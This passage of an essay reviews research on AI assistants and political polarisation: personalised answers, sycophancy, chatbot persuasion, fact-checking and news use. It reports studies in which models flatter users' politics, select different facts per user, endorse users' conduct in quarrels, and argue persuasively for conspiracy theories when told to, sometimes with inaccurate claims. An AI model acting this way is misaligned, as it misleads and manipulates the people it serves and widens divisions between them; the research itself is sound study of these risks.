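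Part of this imbalance arises because the models' default answers were already on the left and had little room to move further. Törnberg and Schimmel think the default answers also accommodate the user the models expect. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most divisive questions, the models' replies gave the Democratic answer as the one a user with no stated identity wanted 75 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own expectations may not match the process that produces its answers. A model might also treat "as a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one.

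The imbalance was much smaller in Timoneda's longer conversations, at least for GPT-5.5 on abortion. Its answers moved about 1.6 points from the default for the most liberal users and 2.0 for the most conservative. Conservatives got answers near the middle mainly because the default was already liberal.

A user's political label and stated opinion also affect a model's answers separately. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules raised investment in renewable energy by 22 per cent and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12 per cent. They asked 13 models for an opinion on each item and varied whether the model received a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither.

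Some models' answers shifted more in response to the description and others' more in response to the opinion, and a model's response to one did not predict its response to the other. The two together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own, such as a religious conservative, which changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far their answers shifted for a user. An instruction to be centrist might therefore correct an assistant's default answer but leave the differences between users almost as large as before. The three AI judges in this study agreed closely on where models started but less well on how far their answers shifted, so the finer comparisons between models are uncertain.

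In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had language models play users who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards these users' initial views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, though many of these moves may have been small. Both systems recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. These findings may still be consistent with Timoneda's results on vaccines, because a chatbot can endorse the consensus to everyone but hedge more with sceptics.

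### Real conversations and stored memories

People who use an assistant for coursework and recipes reveal much less about their politics than a scripted user does. The best available check on this is a two-week experiment by Jain and colleagues with 38 students. Afterwards, the students compared pairs of short explanations of political topics, one written with access to their conversation history and one without, and rated how closely each matched their views from 1 to 4.

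On average, the history made no significant difference. The estimated change was +0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The models also guessed each student's politics. The students judged Claude's guess at least somewhat accurate in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71 per cent. Explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model's picture of the student was very accurate than when it had none. Gender and political leaning had no significant effect on their own.

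A second null result in the same study concerns personal advice. Some models became more agreeable after any long conversation, even one that contained nothing about the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user 9 percentage points more often after unrelated text and 12 points more often after the student's real conversations. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the increases were 5 and 4 points. The length of the conversation may therefore explain some of the agreement that auditors attribute to personalisation. Summary profiles of the user had a much larger effect than the raw conversations in three of the five models, which suggests that the instruction to personalise also matters.

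The sample was small, the students mostly asked about other things, and the researchers had to build their own version of memory because companies do not open theirs to outside testing.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Kekülluoğlu (2025) tested ChatGPT's own memory, using new accounts and the GPT-4o model. One user held typically Republican views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, another held typically Democratic ones, and a third had none. Repeating a statement ten times did not get it stored in memory, but discussing it did. For the Republican user, ChatGPT's replies opposed the view on diversity programmes through 20 messages, and it stored the view only after a direct instruction to remember it. The researchers also entered the same views as custom instructions and compared the results.

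They then asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT gave the account with Republican instructions border security, more local school choice and term limits for Congress. It gave the account with Democratic instructions school funding, automatic voter registration and clean energy. Its answers to all the accounts described voter registration as necessary, but only the answers to the Democratic and blank accounts included problems with the present system, so the selection of facts differed. Answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for every account, and the choice of news stories had no visible connection with the accounts' politics.

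The blank account's answers shared the most words with those given to the user with Democratic instructions. This agrees with the left-leaning defaults that Törnberg and Schimmel measured, but all the similarity scores were low, at 0.32 for this pair and 0.24 for the two sets of custom instructions. The researchers asked most questions only once per account, so ordinary variation could explain some of the differences. They concluded that memory and custom instructions work in similar ways, which is plausible but hard to establish from so few answers.

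### The test that found convergence

The main evidence on the other side is Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He used survey answers from tens of thousands of Americans to create simulated users, who then discussed policy with the leading chatbots. He found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled conversations towards the centre-left, and Grok towards the centre-right. Most people would therefore be pushed slightly to one side, but hardliners on both the left and the right would move away from the extremes. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the wider population.

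James Rosen-Birch criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). The users were language models, and nobody has established that one model's response to another predicts how a person would respond. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position by weighting their starting opinion at 80 per cent and the chatbot's reply at 20 per cent. Burn-Murdoch based the 20 per cent on a study in which people talked to models instructed to persuade them, unlike ordinary chatbots.

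Burn-Murdoch's article reported that the result held after he allowed for sycophancy and for partisan differences in which chatbots people use, and that hardliners still moved towards the centre on average when the chatbot knew their politics. This answers Rosen-Birch's further objection that he had ignored sycophancy, but it doesn't settle whether the same would happen with an assistant that had stored months of conversation.

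The blog post From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) raises the separate problem of what counts as extreme. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, its writer concluded that the survey questions exaggerated the gap between the parties and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent moderation was only movement away from ordinary Democratic opinion. The writer also objects to treating the centre as objective reality, because expert consensus is sometimes wrong. Dan Williams, whom the post quotes, accepts that sycophancy and personalisation will bias chatbots, but expects them to remain more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use.

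### Tailored answers and narrower gaps

The weighting that Rosen-Birch describes makes convergence very likely from the start. If a user begins at x and the chatbot's answer is a, the user ends at

x′ = 0.8x + 0.2a

The new gap between two users is 80 per cent of the old gap plus 20 per cent of the gap between the answers they received, so it can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users were. A chatbot could therefore lean towards each user in every conversation and still appear to reduce polarisation.

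Timoneda's abortion scores provide an example. Suppose one user starts at 0 and another at 10, and each moves a fifth of the way towards an average answer from the table above. The calculation is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether people move that far towards a chatbot's answer, and two of the four sets of answers come from systems that usually refused.

| Answers the two users receive | User who starts at 0 | User who starts at 10 | Gap between them |
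|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's default answer for both (6.8) | 1.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5's tailored answers (4.8 and 8.4) | 1.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Grok 4.3's tailored answers (0.1 and 4.1) | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek's tailored answers (0.1 and 8.2) | 0.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Because GPT-5.5 tailors its answers, users converge about a third less than they would if they all got the same answer, but they still end up closer together than they began. With Grok, the gap narrows only because the liberal user moves, and with DeepSeek it barely narrows. Burn-Murdoch compared users with their own starting positions, whereas the audits compare users with one another. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, tailored reports likewise leave readers further apart than a single paper would.

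Rival assistants give similar answers by default, which is what Matthews had in mind when he compared them to the three television networks. All of Törnberg and Schimmel's models fell within seven percentage points of one another until they learned something about the user. After one sentence about the user, the answers given to a Republican and to a Democrat differed by far more than any two models had differed by default. Answers stay most alike where evidence or a strong moral norm supports one answer, as they did for nearly every system on climate change and for all of them on Nazism.

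How much the answers differ in practice therefore depends on what people tell their assistants. The restaurant owner, who has mostly asked about payroll, might get something close to the default answer on abortion or immigration. The organiser has spent months drafting leaflets, so the assistant has much more information to draw on. If that pattern is common, the most tailored answers will go to the people who care most about politics, who also write the leaflets and speak at the meetings.

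## Experiments on how assistants change what people believe

Audits of chatbots' answers can't show what people come to believe, because two people can read different answers and still end up believing much the same thing, or read the same answer and disagree about it. To measure changes in belief, experimenters randomly assign people to different chatbots and ask what they think before and after a conversation. In most of these experiments, people of both parties move some way towards what the chatbot argues, often whether or not it is right. Chatbots that argue for the same things with everyone therefore tend to bring people's views closer together, while chatbots that argue for different things can push them further apart.

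### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked whether people would accept a fact-check from a chatbot with the opposite politics. They built two chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to convey left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Each had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and to cite a fact-checking service such as Snopes where possible. The researchers did not tell participants that the bots had political leanings, but they showed them sample outlets, such as Mother Jones for one bot and Breitbart for the other, and coloured each citation blue or red.

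In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, in random order, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. In the second study, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, bots assigned | Average change in trust, bot chosen |
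|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made little difference to these changes. When both bots checked headlines correctly, trust in true headlines rose only negligibly more after a check by the bot on the participant's own side. Politics mattered mainly when a true headline favoured the other party. Trust in the headline then rose less after a check by a bot people saw as politically distant than after a check by one they saw as nearer the middle. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

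Most liberals and conservatives who could choose a bot picked the one that leaned their way. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8 per cent of liberals and 75.4 per cent of moderates, and the right-leaning one by 64.2 per cent of conservatives. They lost little accuracy by doing so, since the left-leaning bot judged 88 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 91 per cent. Those figures imply that the two bots disagreed on at most about a third of the true headlines and a quarter of the false ones. The real shares were probably lower, because a headline that misled one bot may well have misled the other.

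When the verdicts differed, the effects were large. Based on the first study's averages, two people who began with equal trust in a true headline and got opposite verdicts would end up about 1.9 points apart on a scale that spans four points.

There is also weak evidence of division among people who chose their bots. Liberals and conservatives began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, but afterwards conservatives trusted these headlines somewhat less than liberals did, even when the bot had correctly called them true. He and colleagues think conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites, which both bots had to cite, may explain part of such differences.

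The bots were more reliable than a general assistant might be. He and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT, without web search, recognised only 15 per cent of true headlines as true and did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Their design had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. The bots also favoured a party rather than adapting to each user. Someone with a personal history with an assistant might trust a slanted check more, or notice the slant less.

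### Conspiracy theories, argued down and up

The starting point for research on chatbots and false beliefs is an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief fell by about a fifth on average. Unlike a leaflet, the model could answer each person's own version of the theory. In later variants of the experiment, the effect came mainly from the facts and evidence the model supplied.

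Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method when hardly any facts were available. Within eleven days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited 1,514 Americans who suspected a plot. Some discussed their suspicions with a model that argued against them, some read a list of the known facts, and some chatted with a model about an unrelated subject.

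On a 100-point scale, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about seven points more than the unrelated chat did. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point more. The list was the part of the experiment most like a newspaper report, since everyone who got it read the same words. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than in earlier experiments and more on advising people to wait for evidence and asking what would change their minds.

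Republicans believed these theories more strongly at the start, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the two parties' supporters changed their beliefs. If both groups change equally, they end up closer to the evidence and the gap between believers and everyone else narrows, but the gap between the parties stays the same.

AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

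| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

If ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory with one undecided person and against it with another, their beliefs would typically end up about 25 points further apart. Party, ideology and religion did not reliably predict how far people moved. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after it misled them than after it corrected them.

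GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to mislead. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. This result comes from one release by one company, and the other three models complied at least 88 per cent of the time.

The instruction to be accurate is the part of the experiment most relevant to a shared factual baseline. It cut the effect of misleading conversations by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes shifted from arguing for the theory to presenting the evidence. When the model did argue for the theory, it still raised belief in it by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Audits have found that assistants select different facts for different users far more often than they state contradictory ones, and this experiment shows that selection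 alone can change what people believe.

Two results are more reassuring. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory dropped below its starting level. People who had been persuaded were also not eager to spread the idea. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. After a conversation that promoted the theory, the share rose by at most nine points for any model, and none of the rises was statistically significant. Private beliefs may therefore drift apart further than public statements suggest, which would make the drift harder to notice.

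These experiments measure what a model can do when instructed. No developer is known to tell its assistant to promote theories a user half believes, but a sufficiently agreeable assistant might come close to doing so without being told to.

### Tailored arguments for a fixed conclusion

Studies of political persuasion have tested personalisation most directly, though only one kind of it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

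The researchers tested three ways of personalising the argument. They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with people's politics and demographics, and used a second model, trained on the same personal information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across the three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation, and no method added as much as one point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made far more difference than personalisation, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6.

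In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is possible because, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes, targeting helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute. If groups mostly respond alike, a persuader has little reason to give each one its own evidence, which helps people keep a common set of facts.

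But all these experiments fixed the conclusion and varied only how the assistant argued for it. An assistant that accommodates its users changes the conclusion to suit the person, so the small effect of tailoring in Hackenburg and colleagues' study is not evidence that accommodation has small effects.

Whether persuasion widens or narrows disagreement depends on who hears which side. Participants who initially disagreed with the assigned position moved by 15.2 points on average, so the rest must have moved by less than the overall average of 9.4. People who already agree have less room to move. A single persuader who argued the same position to everyone would therefore narrow the gap between opponents and supporters.

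A large experiment before the 2024 American presidential election found the same imbalance. Lin and colleagues tested a model on more than 2,300 participants, arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and fitting its case to each person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate it argued for rose by two to three points out of 100, more than a typical political advertisement achieves. Arguing for the candidate a participant already preferred strengthened that preference only slightly, and arguing for the other candidate had a stronger effect, according to a press release on the study (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*). Similar experiments around elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

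Harris and Trump supporters would probably move closer together if they all talked to the same chatbot. If each group picked its own, as most participants in the second study by He and colleagues did, both would become a little firmer in their views and drift slightly apart.

They could also pick up different errors. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though every chatbot was told to stick to facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model that the researchers told to fabricate information made more false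 claims but was no more convincing.

It is doubtful that ordinary conversations would have such effects. Participants in the British study were paid to discuss politics, for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues question whether people would do that voluntarily. Their doubt fits the argument for expecting little change made in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. The models' ability to persuade is less in doubt. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they were more persuasive than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

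### Chatbots that agree with their users

A sycophantic assistant changes its conclusions to match the user's views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that disagreed made them less so. Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and considered it unbiased, but saw the one that disagreed as highly biased.

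The researchers also separated the effects of two parts of sycophancy. The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts changed how extreme and certain people's views were, while its validation of the user affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. An assistant could therefore stop flattering its users, seem more serious, and still divide them just as much if it kept selecting facts that supported their views.

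Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a broader test and got a more hopeful result. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary AI model, some with a model instructed to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody, before making a final choice.

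The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet after chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in choices. People also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic model brought people less close together, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chat. When the researchers asked 249 academics to predict the result, 82 per cent expected AI advice to push people apart.

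Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. In an invented example, the official forecast is 500,000 lost jobs, and an assistant shades the figure by 50,000 towards what each user wants to hear. The restaurant owner reads 550,000 and the union organiser 450,000. If they know roughly how much their assistant shades the figure, they can work back to about 500,000. If the assistant starts shading by 100,000 and they still allow for 50,000, their estimates end up 100,000 apart. In general, the remaining gap is 2(s − e), where s is the actual shading and e is the shading users expect.

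This fits the findings that extra sycophancy reduced convergence and that frequent AI users converged more than others. But discounting works much better on exaggerations than on omissions. A user who knows that an assistant is too kind can correct a figure it has inflated, but cannot work out a poverty forecast it never mentioned.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, and only some effects of models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. The experiments also covered different subjects. People may take advice about dividing an investment portfolio more readily than advice about abortion or guns, since few belong to a party because of how they invest. The ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models the researchers tested, but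 those models were told only which way the user leaned. Jain and colleagues found that some models became considerably more agreeable once they had a stored profile, and nobody has repeated the convergence test with such profiles.

Evidence about private disputes is less encouraging. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found across 11 models that AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with the model for eight rounds (described in the 2025 preprint). If both people in a quarrel used such assistants, they would probably find it harder to make up. But the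 experiments compared sycophantic models with less sycophantic ones, so they do not show that people would have behaved better without AI.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people did a non-political task, trying to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as evidence that AI use may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation of their first guess.

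Personalising an assistant need not mean making it agree with the user. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a personalised bot that drew on ten news outlets, four on the left, three on the right and three in the centre, including the Associated Press. According to the paper's title, such bots can make a network's beliefs more accurate. A shared pool of sources resembles the arrangement that gave readers of rival newspapers much of their common news.

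### How long the effects last

Only some of these researchers contacted participants again, and none followed them for more than about two months.

| Experiment | Did the replies depend on the user? | Last measurement | Effect on the distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | By party leaning, not by person | Straight after | Smaller when verdicts were correct, larger when the bots disagreed |
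| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Yes, they addressed the person's own theory | One to two months, on beliefs about other events | Believers moved towards non-believers |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Yes, they addressed the person's own theory | Straight after, then a correction | Depended on the researchers' instruction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | In some groups | One month, with 36 to 42 per cent of the effect left | Smaller if everyone hears the same side |
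| Lin and colleagues | Yes, they addressed stated preferences | One month, with about a third left | Smaller if everyone hears the same side |
| Rathje and colleagues | Yes, the chatbot agreed or disagreed with the person | After brief conversations | Larger with agreement, smaller with disagreement |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes, the person's leaning shaped the advice | Straight after | Smaller |
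| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, the model endorsed the person's conduct | After a single interaction | Probably larger |

If a conversation raises support for a candidate by three points, only about one point remains a month later. But the experiments tested one or two conversations, whereas an assistant with memory can return to the same theme every week. Repetition might sustain the effect, or people might get used to it and stop responding. These experiments cannot show which would happen.

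The follow-ups on conspiracy theories are harder to interpret because they asked about new events. The second attempt on Trump's life, by a gunman hiding on one of his properties, came two months after the first. Participants who had received the earlier debunking had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking had no detectable effect on belief in theories about an attack on a church in Michigan, though it slightly lowered belief in conspiracies generally. These results are at best suggestive evidence that a single conversation leaves people more sceptical of the next theory.

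### The same message in private and in public

In every experiment above, each person talked to a chatbot alone. The theory of common knowledge implies that even if every chatbot had given the same accurate answer, participants would have been less ready to act on it together than if they had heard it in public. An experiment in Mexico tested a similar idea without AI.

San Bartolomé Quialana is an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, where violence against women was widespread. In 2013, a researcher working with UNESCO arranged for the community to hear a locally produced audio soap opera that challenged such violence. The 57-minute story followed a loving husband who becomes abusive. The town hall's loudspeaker broadcast it once, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the community.

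The researcher invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's reach to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while the others within reach could hear the broadcast from home. Beyond its reach, randomly chosen households got the same programme on a CD to play at home, and the rest got nothing. The people who delivered the CDs kept other copies out of sight and hinted that the household might be the only one to hear it. In the following days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

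The CD had no detectable effect compared with no programme at all, although every household that received one returned a form to show that it had listened. People invited to the meeting differed clearly from those who got the CD:

- They were more likely to think that their neighbours saw violence against women as a serious problem, by 0.65 standard deviations.
- They were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would raise children to share housework equally.
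- They were 20 points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife.
- They were 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group.

The loudspeaker alone also changed what people thought their neighbours believed, though the evidence that it changed their own attitudes and actions is weaker. Listeners at home did not have to meet anyone, so knowing that the whole neighbourhood could hear the programme seems to have been enough to produce part of the effect.

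The first of these differences bears most directly on common knowledge. The CD's script said that citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, and everyone who heard it heard the same words. Hearing it in private did not convince listeners that their neighbours agreed.

Inviting people to the meeting also made them more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, possibly because the meeting made it plain to everyone how common the violence was.

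The comparison has several weaknesses. The researcher assigned invitations and CDs at random, but the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the areas inside and outside its range might have differed in other ways. The researcher found them similar in household characteristics, and the results held among homes close to the town hall. Only about a quarter of invited households attended the meeting, though others listened from outside or at home. People may also have talked afterwards, which would make it hard to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of knowing that others had heard. The study covered one small community, and its survey a few days later relied mostly on what people said they would do.

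The subject also limits what the experiment can show about facts. A norm against violence depends on what neighbours will tolerate, and so on other people's beliefs, in a way that a job-loss forecast does not. The restaurant owner could learn the forecast from a private answer, and would lack only the assurance that the union organiser had learned it too.

An assistant that gave everyone identical answers would fall somewhere between the CD and the loudspeaker. Unlike the households with CDs, its users know that millions of others use it, and nobody hints that they are the only ones. But they could treat an answer much as the villagers treated a broadcast only if they believed the assistant gave everyone the same answers, and personalisation gives them reason to doubt that.

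## Who uses assistants for news, and what the market rewards

Experimenters give participants something to discuss with a chatbot, but outside experiments most people do not ask chatbots about the news. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of respondents use a chatbot for news in a typical week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. A companion chapter, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that only 1 per cent call a chatbot their main source of news.

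| Group | Use a chatbot for news each week |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 10% |
| Youngest age group | 17% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| South Korea | 14% |
| Greece | 12% |
| United Kingdom (the lowest) | 4% |
| Extremely interested in news | 19% |
| Not very interested in news | 7% |
| Very left-wing | 16% |
| Very right-wing | 15% |

Use of assistants for news doubled within a year in South Korea and Greece but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. In a 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2 per cent of American adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7 per cent said sometimes and 75 per cent said never. Far more Americans use chatbots for any purpose: 49 per cent in 2026, up from 33 per cent two years earlier, according to another Pew survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans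 are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). These figures suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of American chatbot users get news from them often or sometimes. Even a small fraction of users worldwide is a large audience, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.

The surveys probably undercount political use. The Reuters Institute asked about standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Both organisations also asked about "news", but someone who asks an assistant what a wage bill would do may not think of the answer as news.

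Most people who use chatbots for news already follow it closely. About 38 per cent of them are what the Reuters Institute calls "news lovers", compared with 22 per cent of all respondents, and they tend to use many outlets. This fits the prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI will reinforce existing habits. It also means the typical user can check a slanted answer against other sources. But people with strong political views are over-represented too, and an assistant can infer their politics more easily than other users'.

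A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, and 42 per cent ask follow-up questions. Of these users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. About four in ten say they always or often click through to the original story, though people tend to overstate such habits.

### What people still see in common

Social media and video networks now reach the most respondents each week, at 54 per cent, followed by television news at 52 per cent and news organisations' own websites and apps at 51 per cent. The last two figures have each fallen by 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020. Too few people use assistants for news for them to have caused much of that fall. The remaining audiences are not a single public, because "television news" now covers many channels, and a weekly viewer of one may never see another.

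The sources people turn to first for breaking news are a better guide to what they have in common. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a 2025 Pew poll in which 36 per cent of American adults said they would go first to a preferred news organisation, 28 per cent to a search engine, 19 per cent to social media and 1 per cent to a chatbot. In 2018, 54 per cent named a preferred news organisation.

Google mostly responds to searches about breaking news with a row of original reports instead of an AI summary, so search still sends people to publishers when a story is new. It does show summaries for background questions, such as why a war started, where two accounts can most easily select different facts. But Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute.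 In the United States the fall was 38 per cent.

### Which chatbot partisans ask on X

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, but on X anyone can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true, which leaves a public record. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests in English to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two chatbots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

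People who asked Grok questions on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity there were more likely to be Democrats. Both chatbots answered on X, so the make-up of its membership cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence from ordinary use that partisans choose different assistants. Most participants also did so when He and colleagues let them choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot. The X data cover only one platform, whose owner also owns Grok, so they may overstate how much this happens elsewhere.

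Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 per cent, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity about the same post would have got contradictory answers about one time in seven. Some of that disagreement reflects hard questions more than partisan chatbots, since human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 posts. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another.

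Renault and his co-authors also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when the researchers told people that Grok had written a check, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. He and colleagues did not tell people in their experiment that the bots had a political leaning, and the bots' politics mattered little. A chatbot's reputation may therefore divide people even when the content of its answers does not.

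People's choice of assistant is more partisan than the questions they ask. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined a tenth of the requests to Grok that used phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. About half of the posts whose subject the software could classify concerned politics, government or war. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts true. By Grok's judgement, then, users asked about accurate posts roughly as often as inaccurate ones. Confirming true reports may do as much to maintain a shared set of facts as correcting false ones.

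In X's older system, Community Notes, users write corrections to posts, and X displays a correction to everybody who sees the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts that people asked Grok about carried such a note. Grok replied within about a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. X's rules also prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post.

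After Grok arrived, users wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than expected from the trend of the previous three months, according to a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou described in Indicator, a publication on digital deception. Three months is a short baseline, and the decline may have had other causes. If people are replacing notes with Grok, they get a message sooner, but according to research Wack and Warren cite, it often reaches a small audience, whereas everyone sees a note.

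### Search and feeds before assistants

Researchers spent more than a decade asking whether software or users' own choices did more to make people see different news, and the clearest answer came from research on search engines. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green, Ruck and colleagues (2023) recorded which results Google showed American volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 elections and which pages they then visited. The volunteers chose more news that matched their politics, and more unreliable news, than Google had shown them.

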